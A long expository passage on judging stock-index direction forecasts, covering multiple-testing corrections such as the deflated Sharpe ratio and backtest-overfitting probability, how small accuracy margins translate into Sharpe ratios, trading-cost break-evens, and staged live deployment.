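White's reality check, introduced in 2000, tests whether the best of many models beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes it as a bootstrap that accounts for every strategy examined. The researcher averages each model's daily advantage over the benchmark and finds the largest average. They then resample the days many times, using the same days for all models to preserve the correlations between them. In each sample, they subtract each model's original average from its new one, which simulates a world where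 no model is better than the benchmark, and find the largest result. The p-value is the share of samples in which that result is at least as high as the original largest average.

Suppose the best of 100 models is right on 56% of 500 days. Its p-value is 0.004 when it is tested alone against 50%. If the models are independent and have no skill, the best one reaches at least 56% about 34% of the time, so the reality check should give a p-value near 0.34. The best model would need to be right on about 57.3% of days to pass at the 5% level.

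White's test can become too cautious when the comparison includes very poor models, because it assumes each is as good as the benchmark and so overestimates how easily luck could produce the best result. Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem. It divides each model's advantage by its standard error and gives clearly inferior models little influence on the p-value. Upadhyay applied it to 60 combinations of model, input and horizon in each of two futures markets. The p-value was 1.000 in both, because no combination had a smaller error than the no-change forecast.

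Both tests require the daily results of every model. A reader who has only the best model's daily results and the number of trials can use a simpler correction.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a backtest for the number of trials and for returns that are not normally distributed. They begin with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N useless strategies would be expected to reach:

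SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching value of a standard normal variable. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which is a probability, is then

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1) × SR²/4) ),

where SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per day, T the number of days, s the skewness of its returns and k their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Negative skewness and fat tails lower the result, because a few large losses can be missing from a short record.

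*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a programming tutorial, works through a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over five years of 250 days. It is the best of 100 trials, whose annual ratios have a variance of 0.5. Its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The daily Sharpe ratio is 2.5/√250 = 0.158.
2. The trials' daily ratios have a standard deviation of √(0.5/250) = 0.0447.
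3. For N = 100, the bracket in the first formula is 2.53, so SR₀ = 0.0447 × 2.53 = 0.113 a day, or 1.79 a year.
4. The numerator is (0.158 − 0.113) × √1,249 = 1.59.
5. The denominator is √(1 + 0.474 + 0.056) = 1.24.
6. The ratio is 1.28, and Φ(1.28) = 0.90.

The strategy falls short of the usual 95% standard. If it had been the only trial, SR₀ would be zero, the ratio in the last step would be 4.5, and the result would be almost certain. With 46 trials, the strategy would just reach 95%.

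The answer depends on counting every trial. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of trading strategies found by language models, takes N and V from an automatic record of every distinct strategy evaluated, including each refinement. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) also keeps such a record. With 545 trials and only 139 test days, its SR₀ was 0.26 daily, or more than 4 annualized, far above the Sharpe ratio of any of its strategies. Later exploratory work brought the total to 1,620 trials, which would raise the daily SR₀ only to about 0.29, because each further trial adds less to the expected maximum.

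Counting near-identical trials as independent makes the correction for multiple trials too strict, and leaving out abandoned experiments makes it too lenient. The second error is harder for a reader to detect. A researcher can also add trials without running any code, for example by choosing an indicator because others have reported success with it on the same years.

A quicker rule of thumb in finance halves any Sharpe ratio from a backtest. *Backtesting* (2015) calls this a serious mistake, because the correction for multiple tests should be small for the highest ratios and large for marginal ones. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, shows why. It multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, and the researcher then converts the new p-value back into a Sharpe ratio. For ten years of data and 20 tests, with two-sided p-values:

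| Sharpe ratio in the backtest | After the correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 61% |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 1.30 | 14% |

### The probability of backtest overfitting

While the methods above test the winning model, *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) tests the way it was chosen. The paper estimates how often the model with the best past results does worse than the median model on days not used to make the choice.

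To estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, the researcher splits the daily profits of all the models into the same equal blocks of time, using an even number of blocks, such as 16. The researcher picks the model that did best on half the blocks and records its rank among all the models on the other half. The researcher repeats this for every possible choice of half the blocks, which gives 12,870 comparisons with 16 blocks. The estimate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen model ranks below the median on the blocks not used to pick it.

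If past results don't help predict future ones, this share averages about 50%. In one of Bailey and colleagues' examples, it was 74%. The chosen strategies had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 on the selection blocks, but about 78% of them lost money on the test blocks. For a real investment strategy, the share was 4%, and about 3% of the comparisons showed losses. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when the share is above 5%.

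A low share doesn't mean a model makes money, because the share will also be close to zero if all the models lose money and one consistently loses the least. The method also tests only the choice between models, not how each was fitted. For a neural network, the daily profits should therefore come from a walk-forward test, or overfitting during training will go unnoticed.

Bailey and colleagues prefer this to reserving one final test period. Researchers usually know how markets behaved in the reserved years, and a single period may make a bad strategy look good or a good one look bad. A single test period also doesn't account for how many models the researcher tried. These objections are strongest when the researcher returns to the same test period after each failure, and weaker when a single, fixed model is tested once on new data, although that test may still be too short to detect a small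 edge.

### How backtests compare with later results

If selection inflates backtests, strategies should perform worse on new data. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez tested this on 215 stock, bond, currency and commodity strategies that 15 investment banks had sold to investors. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, reports that the median Sharpe ratio fell from 1.20 in backtests to 0.31 live.

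*Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (Mathematical Investor, 2017) describes a study by Suhonen and his co-authors of 215 strategies, with backtests averaging 10.7 years and live records averaging 4.6 years. The median strategy lost 72% of its Sharpe ratio when it went live, and the median stock strategy lost 80%. Only 18 strategies did better live than in the backtest, and 65 had a negative ratio. When the researchers compared only the three years on either side of the launch, to reduce the influence of the 2008 crash, the median loss was still 62%.

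Bad luck can't explain a fall this large. Over 4.6 years, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.47. If the true ratios had been 1.20, only about one strategy in 200 should have had a negative live result. With true ratios of 0.31, about a quarter should have, close to the 30% observed. This comparison is rough because the strategies' results are correlated, but only a very bad period could have produced the whole difference.

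Overfitting is the most likely main cause. Complex strategies have more settings to adjust to past data, and the most complex lost 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. Competition after launch may also explain some of the fall, as in McLean and Pontiff's study of published patterns, where returns fell by 58%.

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, studied 888 strategies that users had built on Quantopian, an online trading platform, each with at least six months of data from after the backtest. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The gap between the two was larger for strategies that their creators had backtested more often, as expected if repeated testing causes overfitting. Measures of risk, such as volatility, predicted later results better.

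The 2.5% is low partly because the later records were short. Over six months, luck alone gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, even those exact ratios would explain only a third of the variation in six-month results, though that is still far more than the backtests explained.

Backtests can be more reliable than this. When the AI agents in Bencsik and colleagues' experiments validated on a later period, their scores almost always held up on new data, though the signal in those experiments was stronger than in next-day index direction.

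### What to settle before the test

Many of the choices that inflate results look harmless one at a time. Locking the analysis plan before seeing the test data, as Upadhyay did, prevents a researcher from changing the measure, the threshold or the list of models afterwards. The plan should also fix the end date, because a researcher who runs a two-sided 5% test at the end of each year and stops at the first significant result will find an effect in a coin-flipper's record about 19% of the time over ten years.

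Neural networks need repeated training runs, because a different random start can produce different predictions. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a study of quantum-inspired networks for ranking stocks, reran many of its networks two months later and published both sets of Sharpe ratios with the correlation between them, so readers can see how much a result depends on the run. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* points out that the same strategy can also give different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs. Correcting for the number of trials will not reveal this difference.

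Training a model repeatedly is no substitute for testing it on more days. Suppose a researcher trains a useless network 30 times and tests every run on the same 500 days, with a correlation of 0.6 between the runs' results. The average accuracy has a standard error of about 1.75 points, compared with 2.24 for a single run. Even an unlimited number of runs would reduce it only to 1.73, because all of them are tested on the same lucky or unlucky days. If the researcher reports the best run instead of the average, the expected accuracy is 52.9%.

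A study that finds no edge should state the smallest one it could have detected. For a comparison with 50%, at the one-sided 5% level and with 80% power, the smallest detectable edge over n days is about 124/√n percentage points. That is 5.6 points for 500 days, 3.9 for 1,000 and 1.8 for 5,000. A score of 50.5% over 1,000 days isn't significant, but it is still compatible with a true accuracy of 53%. Planting an artificial signal in the data, as Upadhyay did, gives a detection limit for the whole procedure, including how well the model learns.

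## What a small accuracy margin is worth in money

The simplest way to trade direction forecasts is to buy the index when the model predicts a rise and sell it short when the model predicts a fall. If the model is right with probability p whatever the size of the move, as Zhang assumes, the average daily gain is

(2p − 1) × average absolute return.

If returns are normally distributed, the average absolute return is 0.80 times the standard deviation. With a daily volatility of 1%, trading on a model that is right 52% of the time and wrong 48% earns 0.04 × 0.80%, or about 3.2 basis points a day before costs. That is about 8% a year, at the same risk as holding the index.

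### From accuracy to a Sharpe ratio

Dividing the average gain by the volatility and multiplying by √252 gives

yearly Sharpe ratio ≈ 12.7 × (2p − 1).

Volatility cancels, so the formula applies equally in calm and turbulent markets. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal, the model is right more often on large moves, and the ratio is instead 12.7 times the information coefficient (IC). The last column below uses the arcsine formula, which relates the IC to accuracy.

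| Accuracy | Sharpe ratio if skill is the same on all moves | Sharpe ratio if forecasts and returns are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 52% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 53% | 0.76 | 1.19 |
| 55% | 1.27 | 1.98 |
| 60% | 2.53 | 3.91 |

Fat tails lower these figures a little, because they make the average move smaller relative to the standard deviation. Using Zhang's estimate for the S&P 500 would reduce the 12.7 to about 11.8.

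These ratios are long-run averages, and a single year can differ widely from them. With a true accuracy of 52%, the trader expects to gain 8% in a year, with a standard deviation of 16%, and so loses money in about three years out of ten, even before costs.

An average daily return also overstates how fast the money grows. *High-performance stock index trading* (Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis, 2019) gives an extreme example in which returns of −99%, +100% and +100% average about +34% but turn one euro into four cents. At a daily volatility of 1%, the effect lowers growth by only about half a basis point a day, but that is still a sixth of the average daily return of a model that is right 52% of the time.

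The table provides a quick check on published accuracies. The US market's Sharpe ratio was 0.51 from 1931 to 2020, so a model with 52% accuracy would match it. An accuracy of 60%, which Weinberg reports for the S&P 500, implies a ratio of at least 2.5. *WaveFuse*'s 70.5% for the DAX implies more than 5. With a daily volatility of 1%, a strategy with that ratio would turn $1,000 into more than $3 million in ten years, before costs.

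A study can pass this check without showing skill. Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis describe a 2017 study by Zhong and Enke that predicted the S&P 500's direction with 58.1% accuracy. By the formula, that accuracy implies a Sharpe ratio of about 2.1. The study's trading rule, which held either the index or Treasury bills, had a mean daily return of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.7%, which gives a ratio of about 2.3. The two figures are close, but a market that rose steadily over the 377 test days could have produced both without any forecasting, and the study reported no simple baseline for that period.

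### Why a very small R² can be worth having

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, tested whether valuation ratios, interest rates and similar variables could have predicted the S&P 500's monthly and annual returns since 1927. Goyal and Welch had earlier found that the historical average return almost always forecast returns better than such variables did. Campbell and Thompson added two common-sense restrictions, ignoring a variable whenever its estimated effect had the wrong sign and replacing any negative forecast with zero. These restrictions never made the forecasts worse and almost always improved them. The resulting R² values on new data were small, but they showed that even a very small R² can greatly improve an investor's portfolio.

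An R² looks small next to 100%, but for an investor the useful comparison is with the market's squared Sharpe ratio. Suppose an investor holds an amount of the index proportional to its expected return divided by its variance. The expected gain is then proportional to the average squared expected return. A forecast raises that average from μ², where μ is the long-run mean return, to μ² plus the variance of the forecasts. Dividing by the variance of returns gives

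gain with the forecast / gain without it ≈ 1 + R²/S²,

where S is the market's Sharpe ratio over the forecast period. With a yearly ratio of 0.5, S² is 2.1% for a month and 0.10% for a day. A monthly R² of 0.5% therefore raises the expected gain by about a quarter, and a daily R² of 0.10% doubles it. The investor also takes more risk to earn this. At unchanged risk, the daily forecast raises the Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to 0.71.

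Under Zhang's assumptions, 0.10% is also the highest daily R² that a model with 52% accuracy can reach. The two results agree because Zhang's maximum R² equals the squared daily Sharpe ratio from trading the predicted sign.

A model can therefore be worth money even if it is less accurate than always predicting a rise. Suppose the index beats cash by an average of 3.2 basis points a day. A model predicts a rise on half of all days, and the index beats cash by an average of 6.4 basis points on those days and by nothing on the others. The model's accuracy is about 52%, below the 53.7% from always predicting a rise. A trader who holds the index only on the predicted up days, and cash on the rest, earns the same average return as someone who always holds the index. The trader's volatility is about 0.71% a day instead of 1%, which raises the Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to 0.72 before costs.

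Campbell and Thompson's restricted models never forecast a negative return, so their value comes entirely from helping the investor decide how much of the index to hold.

### How accuracy and profit come apart

A model that is right on most days can still lose money if it is wrong on the largest moves. In this example, model A is right on six days out of ten, and model B predicts the opposite direction every day.

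| Day | Index return | Model A's call | Gain for A | Gain for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3% | up | +0.3% | −0.3% |
| 2 | −1.5% | up | −1.5% | +1.5% |
| 3 | +0.2% | up | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| 4 | −0.4% | down | +0.4% | −0.4% |
| 5 | +1.2% | down | −1.2% | +1.2% |
| 6 | +0.5% | up | +0.5% | −0.5% |
| 7 | −0.2% | down | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| 8 | −2.0% | up | −2.0% | +2.0% |
| 9 | +0.3% | up | +0.3% | −0.3% |
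| 10 | +1.0% | down | −1.0% | +1.0% |
| Total | | | −3.8% | +3.8% |

Model A has an accuracy of 60% and loses 3.8%, while model B has an accuracy of 40% and gains 3.8%. The general formula needs a second term:

average gain = (2p − 1) × average absolute return + 2 × covariance of being right with the size of the move,

where being right counts as 1 and being wrong as 0. For model A, the first term is +0.15% a day and the second is −0.53%.

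Jordà and Taylor (2010), in *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies*, give an example that doesn't depend on a short run of days. A currency returns +2%, +1%, −1% or −2% with equal probability. Signal A predicts the small moves perfectly but has a large random error on the big ones. Signal B predicts the big moves perfectly but has the same random error on the small ones. The two signals have the same typical forecast error. Signal A is right about direction 79% of the time, and trading on it earns 0.66% per period. Signal B is right 77% of the time, but trading on it earns 1.04%.

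The always-up rule has a milder form of signal A's problem. By the simple formula, its 53.7% accuracy on the S&P 500 should produce a Sharpe ratio of about 0.9, but the US market earned only 0.51 over a similar period. The largest falls tend to be bigger than the largest rises, so the rule is wrong on some of the days that affect returns most.

Pfeffer and colleagues found similar cases in their Bitcoin tests. Their model trained to minimise absolute error correctly predicted the direction of 51.0% of 15-minute moves. The simple formula would give it an annualised Sharpe ratio of about +3, but trading on its predictions produced a ratio of −5.0 before costs. It was right on only 47.3% of moves larger than one standard deviation. On one-hour moves, the same kind of model was right 51.8% of the time and had a ratio of −1.1. But the 15-minute test lasted only about 21 days, so the annualised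 ratio has a standard error of about 4. Luck may explain both the −5.0 and the best model's +7.1 in the same test.

Measures of forecast error are an even poorer guide to profit than accuracy is. Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis illustrate this with an index that closes at 101, 100, 98 and 101 on four successive days. Forecasts of 95, 92 and 105 for the last three days get the direction right every time, with an average error of 5 points. Forecasts of 102, 101 and 97 have a smaller average error, 3 points, but get the direction wrong every time.

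Pfeffer and colleagues' break-even accuracy, at which a noisy forecast only matches the error of a zero forecast, is also about error, not money. The formula is

break-even accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(k/s)/π, where k = 1 − √(1 − s²),

and s is the standard deviation of the forecast's noise relative to that of returns. When s is 0.5, a model with 57% accuracy falls short of the required 58.3%, but trading its calls would earn a Sharpe ratio of about 2.8 before costs. A researcher who chose models by squared error would discard it.

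This mismatch may explain why firms buy professional forecasts even though a naive model's errors are often about as small, a puzzle that Leitch and Tanner (1991) raised in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*. They found only a very weak relation between the usual error measures and the profit the forecasts earned. Similarly, Jordà and Taylor found that several of the variables Goyal and Welch had dismissed because of their forecast errors produced consistently profitable trades in US shares on new data.

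Directional accuracy is usually a better guide to profit than the size of the forecast error. In currency trading, a correct call on the exchange rate doesn't guarantee a profit, because the trader also earns or pays the difference in interest rates. Even so, Moosa and Vaz (2015) found in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* that profit was more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with the size of the error. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* recommends a score that uses both the direction and the size of the actual move. For someone who buys or sells according to the predicted direction, the natural score of this kind is the average trading gain, reported alongside accuracy.

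### How trading costs use up the gain

Moving from a long position to a short one means selling the index twice, once to close the old position and once to open the new one. Each change of call therefore costs about as much as one round trip, a purchase followed by a sale. If the call changes on a share f of days and a round trip costs c, then

average daily cost = f × c.

With 1% daily volatility, a model that is right 52% of the time earns 3.2 basis points a day before trading costs. If its prediction changes every day, a round-trip cost of 3.2 basis points cancels that gain. If the prediction changes every second day, which is typical when up and down predictions are equally common and independent from day to day, the break-even cost is 6.4 basis points. If it changes once every ten days, the break-even cost is 32 basis points.

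Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the accuracy a trader needs to break even:

break-even accuracy = 1/2 + f × c / (2 × average absolute return).

| Round-trip cost | Call changes every day | Every second day | Every tenth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 basis point | 50.6% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| 5 basis points | 53.1% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| 10 basis points | 56.3% | 53.1% | 50.6% |
| 20 basis points | 62.5% | 56.3% | 51.3% |
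| 40 basis points | 75.1% | 62.5% | 52.5% |

The figures in the last column are harder to achieve than they look. A next-day signal usually fades quickly, so a trader who holds each position for ten days loses most of the accuracy the model had on the first day.

Index futures are cheap enough to trade that costs needn't be the main obstacle. Upadhyay assumed a round-trip cost of 0.75 index points for S&P 500 futures, which is about 1.25 basis points if the index is at 6,000. A 52% model whose prediction changes every second day would then keep about 2.6 of the 3.2 basis points it makes per day before costs. At *WaveFuse*'s assumed cost of 10 basis points, the same model would lose 1.8 basis points a day.

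Costs matter more over shorter periods, because prices move less but a trade costs the same. In Saidd's data, the S&P 500's hourly returns had a standard deviation of 0.235%. The best network was right 50.9% of the time on the stock indices. Even if that accuracy reflected real skill, trading on its predictions would earn only about 0.34 basis points an hour before costs. Changing position every two hours would cost about 0.63 basis points an hour at the futures price above.

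Trading only on the strongest forecasts reduces trading costs. Suppose a jointly normal model has 52% accuracy and the trader closes each position after a day, at a round-trip cost of 5 basis points. Trading every day earns almost exactly 5 basis points a day before costs, so costs cancel nearly all of it. If the trader acts only when the forecast move is larger than 5 basis points, which happens on about 43% of days, the profit after costs is 1.5 basis points a day, averaged over all days. This works only if the forecasts have the right scale and the larger ones are more reliable.

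Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis built an index strategy on a similar idea. They tuned an LSTM for profit instead of accuracy, and based each trade on where the forecast fell in the distribution of predicted returns. They report that the strategy gained 340% on the S&P 500 from October 2010 to May 2018, far more than buying and holding. That is about 21% a year. If daily volatility was 1%, the Sharpe ratio would be about 1.3, which a strategy that trades every day would need about 55% accuracy to match. That accuracy is possible but high, and some of the gain came from a market that mostly rose.

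### Why many stocks can make 51% look impressive

A weak signal becomes far more valuable when a trader can use it on many assets at once. Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management" expresses this as

Sharpe ratio ≈ IC × √(number of independent bets per year).

If a trader sizes one bet in proportion to the forecast, the average gain divided by the gain's standard deviation is about equal to the IC. Spreading the same money over N independent bets, where N is called the breadth, leaves the average gain unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √N.

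A daily trader of one index makes 252 bets a year, so an IC of 0.03 produces a Sharpe ratio of about 0.48. With 100 independent bets a day, the same IC would produce 4.8. But bets on different assets are rarely independent. If the results of N bets have an average correlation of r, they are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent bets. Even with a correlation of 0.01, bets on 3,000 stocks are equivalent to about 97 independent ones. Bets on four stock indices with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4, which raises the Sharpe ratio by only a fifth compared with trading one index.

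Fischer and Krauss's LSTM fits this rule fairly well. An accuracy of 54.3% on a single asset would give a Sharpe ratio of 1.1. They traded 20 stocks a day, so we multiply by √20 to get 4.9. The actual ratio before costs was 5.8, according to Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis.

Rahimikia and colleagues provide the largest example. They collected daily returns from 94 countries and regions from 1990 to 2023 and tested their models mainly on US stocks from 2001 onwards. For each test year, they trained the models only on earlier years, except for public foundation models they used without further training. At the end of each day, they ranked the stocks by predicted return, bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth, with half the total position on each side.

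The study compared public foundation models, fine-tuned versions of them, and versions trained from scratch on financial data. The main benchmark was CatBoost, a conventional model built from many decision trees. The table gives results before costs for models that received the last 512 daily returns. Every stock counts the same in the equal-weighted portfolios, while larger companies count for more in the value-weighted ones.

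| Model | Accuracy | R² | Sharpe ratio, equal-weighted | Sharpe ratio, value-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 51.16% | −0.03% | 6.39 | 0.32 |
| Chronos, no further training | 51.01% | −1.37% | 2.92 | 0.29 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | 50.27% | −1.89% | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch on US returns | 51.36% | −0.59% | 5.42 | 1.04 |
| TimesFM, trained from scratch on US returns | 51.12% | −14.75% | 3.61 | 0.51 |

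More training data helped some of the foundation models. When Rahimikia and colleagues trained TimesFM on global returns and monthly company characteristics, its equal-weighted ratio rose to 7.62. When they replaced the company data with artificial series, the ratio was 7.07. Much of the improvement therefore came from more varied training data rather than from information about companies. CatBoost got worse when they trained it on global returns.

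Accuracy and R² are poor guides to which portfolio did best. Another public model, Toto, had an R² of −111% but a Sharpe ratio of 6.10. A portfolio of this kind depends only on how the model ranks the stocks, so forecasts can be far too large without affecting it if they are in the right order. The ranking can also be informative but reversed. With only five days of returns as input, the public Chronos model had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that it predicted recent moves would continue when they tended to reverse, but a trader would have had to know this in advance to profit from it.

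An accuracy of 51.16% on one asset would give a Sharpe ratio of only 0.29. Reaching CatBoost's 6.39 at that accuracy would take about 470 independent bets a day. The portfolio held about 620 of the roughly 3,100 stocks in the test data on an average day, which makes the result possible. Choosing only the stocks with the most extreme forecasts also helps, as do the short positions, which cancel much of the movement common to all stocks.

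But the profits came mostly from small companies. CatBoost had an accuracy of 52.39% and a Sharpe ratio of 12.69 among the smallest quarter of stocks, compared with 50.95% and 0.16 among the largest quarter. Large companies determine the S&P 500's direction, so even this very broad study gives little reason to expect profits from trading the index.

Small companies' shares are also the most expensive to trade. Rahimikia and colleagues recalculated the ratios with a daily charge on every position. The last column uses costs of about 11 basis points for larger companies and 21 for smaller ones.

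| Model | Before costs | 20 basis points | 40 basis points | Costs by company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 6.39 | −0.47 | −7.32 | 0.16 |
| Chronos, trained on US returns | 5.42 | −2.00 | −9.42 | −1.34 |
| TimesFM, trained on global returns and company data | 7.62 | −0.07 | −7.75 | 0.60 |
| TimesFM, trained on global returns and artificial series | 7.07 | 0.06 | −6.95 | 0.71 |

At 40 basis points, every model in the cost comparison had a negative ratio. A charge of 20 basis points a day adds up to 50% a year, slightly more than the 47% that CatBoost's portfolio earned. The portfolio would therefore have broken even at about 19 basis points a day.

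This calculation overstates trading costs in one respect, because it applies them to stocks that stay in the portfolio as well as to new ones. If the trader replaced only half the positions each day, a cost of 40 basis points per replacement would amount to 20 basis points a day, and CatBoost would come close to breaking even. However, a large fund trading small stocks would move prices against itself, and borrowing their shares to sell short can be expensive or impossible. The ratios before costs also weakened towards the end of the test period for all kinds of model, so the averages overstate what a trader could have earned recently.

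Spreading bets across many stocks therefore raises trading costs. An index trader pays perhaps one basis point per round trip but makes only one bet a day. Trading thousands of small stocks allows hundreds of bets a day, but the costs can reduce a Sharpe ratio of 6 to almost zero.

### When a detectable pattern is too weak to pay

Küçükoğlu calls the point beyond which an AI agent can no longer turn a statistically detectable pattern into useful results the "learnability threshold." *Beyond Random Walks* explores this threshold in simulated markets, some orderly and some noisy, that include trading costs. It compares a simple trading rule with a learning agent trained to copy it. Once the signal becomes too weak relative to the noise, learning stops improving the agent's results, while the simple rule keeps performing consistently.

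The comparison favours the simple rule, because an agent trained to imitate a rule is unlikely to beat it. The simulation therefore doesn't show that rules beat learned models in general. But its result is consistent with the effect of estimation error, since a model with many parameters can lose more from fitting noise than it gains from a weak signal. A fixed rule requires no estimation, though someone still has to choose the right one.

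Trading costs set a separate threshold, even for a trader who knows the pattern exactly. Suppose a pattern allows 51% accuracy, the predicted direction changes every second day and a round trip costs 10 basis points. The trader earns 1.6 basis points a day before costs and pays 5 in costs. With 61 years of data, a researcher could probably show that the pattern was real, but trading on it would still lose money.

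An index trader can also have a profitable signal that would take many years to confirm. If futures cost 1.25 basis points per round trip, a true accuracy of 52% would be profitable, with a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 after costs. Confirming that profit with 80% power would take about 37 years of trading results. Testing the accuracy directly would take 15 years, because a few large moves affect the hit rate less. Upadhyay's daily Nasdaq signal made money in the blind data, but too little to distinguish it from trading in random directions.

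## When and how far to rely on such a model in trading

A trader with a promising model can't wait 37 years for proof that it makes money, but can commit money in stages so that a mistake costs little while the evidence is weak.

| Decision | Evidence for it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Leakage, no gain over simple rules, or an expected profit below trading costs | Days |
| Run without money | A clean backtest that still looks useful after allowing for every model tried | Days to weeks |
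| Trade small | Live forecasts that match a later rerun on stored data | Two or three months |
| Enlarge | Actual costs close to the assumed ones, and a longer record that raises the estimate of accuracy | Years |
| Stop | Broken inputs, excessive costs, a loss limit, or an alarm from a sequential test | Days to years |

Most models should fail at the first step, which uses only some computing time. But requiring a statistically significant result before going further is too strict. A model with a true accuracy of 52% reaches significance in only about one in six one-year tests, so the requirement would eliminate most of the few useful models. A model can go further if the best estimate of its accuracy, after allowing for luck and selection, exceeds the break-even accuracy. Küçükoğlu also recommends testing before committing capital, and suggests that AI may be more useful for checking whether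 a strategy can work than as an automatic source of profit.

Running the model live without trading on it tests the data and the software. Each day, the developer stores the forecast and its inputs before the outcome is known. After two or three months, they rerun the model for the same days using the historical database. If the forecasts differ, the database may contain revised figures or prices that arrived after the original forecast was made, and the backtest probably had the same fault. The hit rate from this trial is almost no use for judging the model's skill, because over 60 trading days it has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

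This stage also exposes a shortcut in many backtests, which use today's close as an input and assume that the trader buys at that same close. In practice, the trader must either send the order a few minutes earlier, using an earlier price, or trade after the close. Suppose the model relies only on today's return, which has a standard deviation of 1%, and the last few minutes add an independent move of about 0.1%. The earlier forecast then has the opposite sign from the forecast at the close on about 3% of days. This problem is small, but it will be larger for models that react to short-lived moves.

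Trading small amounts shows what trades actually cost. If the price paid differs from the assumed price by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 basis points, 100 trades are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.3 basis points. A trader who changes position every second day would make 100 trades in under ten months, long before the model's accuracy becomes clear.

### What calibrated probabilities look like

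A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives a 54% chance of a rise, the market rises about 54% of the time.

For next-day direction, calibrated probabilities stay close to 50%. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal, the average return is zero, and the information coefficient (IC) is 0.05, the probability of the predicted direction averages 51.6%. It lies between 50% and 54% on about 95% of days and exceeds 55% about three times a year. In a market that rises on 53.7% of days, the chance of a rise would be between about 50% and 58% on 95% of days.

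The Brier score shows how little there is to gain. If the true chance of a rise is always p and the model always gives q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

With p = 52%, the scores are as follows, where lower is better:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 |
| 52% | 0.2496 |
| 54% | 0.2500 |
| 60% | 0.2560 |
| 90% | 0.3940 |

Forecasting the correct probability improves the score by only 0.0004, and overstating it by two points loses the whole improvement. In a rising market, the benchmark should be the long-run share of up days. Forecasting a 53.7% chance of an up day every day would score 0.2486 if that share held, so a model that scores 0.2490 would be worse than this constant forecast.

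A stated probability of 90% is a reason to doubt the model, because with an IC of 0.05 it would require a forecast about 26 standard deviations from its average. It is more likely that the model is badly calibrated, that its inputs include information from after the forecast time, or that it is predicting a move that has already begun, as in Chen's same-day test on SPY. Kronos-small was poorly calibrated, since its simulated paths usually agreed on the direction even though its intraday forecasts showed no skill.

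Such overconfidence is easy to detect. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each call would get six or fewer out of ten right only 1.3% of the time, while a model with 52% accuracy would do so 79% of the time.

A developer can correct overconfidence by shrinking the probabilities towards 50%. One method converts each probability q into its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), and multiplies this by a factor estimated on validation data. If events given a 60% chance happen 52% of the time, the factor is about 0.2. With 1,000 validation days and typical log-odds of 0.4, its standard error is about 0.16. The factor would then be far enough below 1 to show that the original probabilities were too extreme, but only a little over one standard error above 0, which is weak evidence that the model has any skill.

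### Staying out on uncertain days

A trader can use the probabilities to trade only on days when the prediction is relatively far from 50%. This raises accuracy on the days traded but leaves fewer days on which to test it. The table continues the example with an IC of 0.05 and no upward drift. The last column gives the time needed to distinguish the accuracy from 50%, using the same error rates as the earlier calculations.

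| Days traded | Accuracy on those days | Trades a year | Years to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51.6% | 252 | 24 |
| Most confident half | 52.5% | 126 | 19 |
| Most confident fifth | 53.5% | 50 | 25 |
| Most confident tenth | 54.1% | 25 | 36 |

Skipping a moderate number of the model's least confident days makes its skill slightly easier to confirm, while trading on only the most confident tenth of days makes it harder. Skipping days also saves trading costs, which may be a better reason to do it than the higher accuracy.

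As with the choice of model, the researcher should choose the threshold on validation data, write it down, and apply it once to later days. The results should include the number of days the rule selected and the accuracy of the always-up rule on the same days.

Even a careful test can't easily show that the model is more accurate on the days when it is most confident. In the example, it is right on 53.5% of the most confident fifth of days and 51.1% of the rest. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 67 years of daily data. Testing the same rule on several markets would shorten this somewhat.

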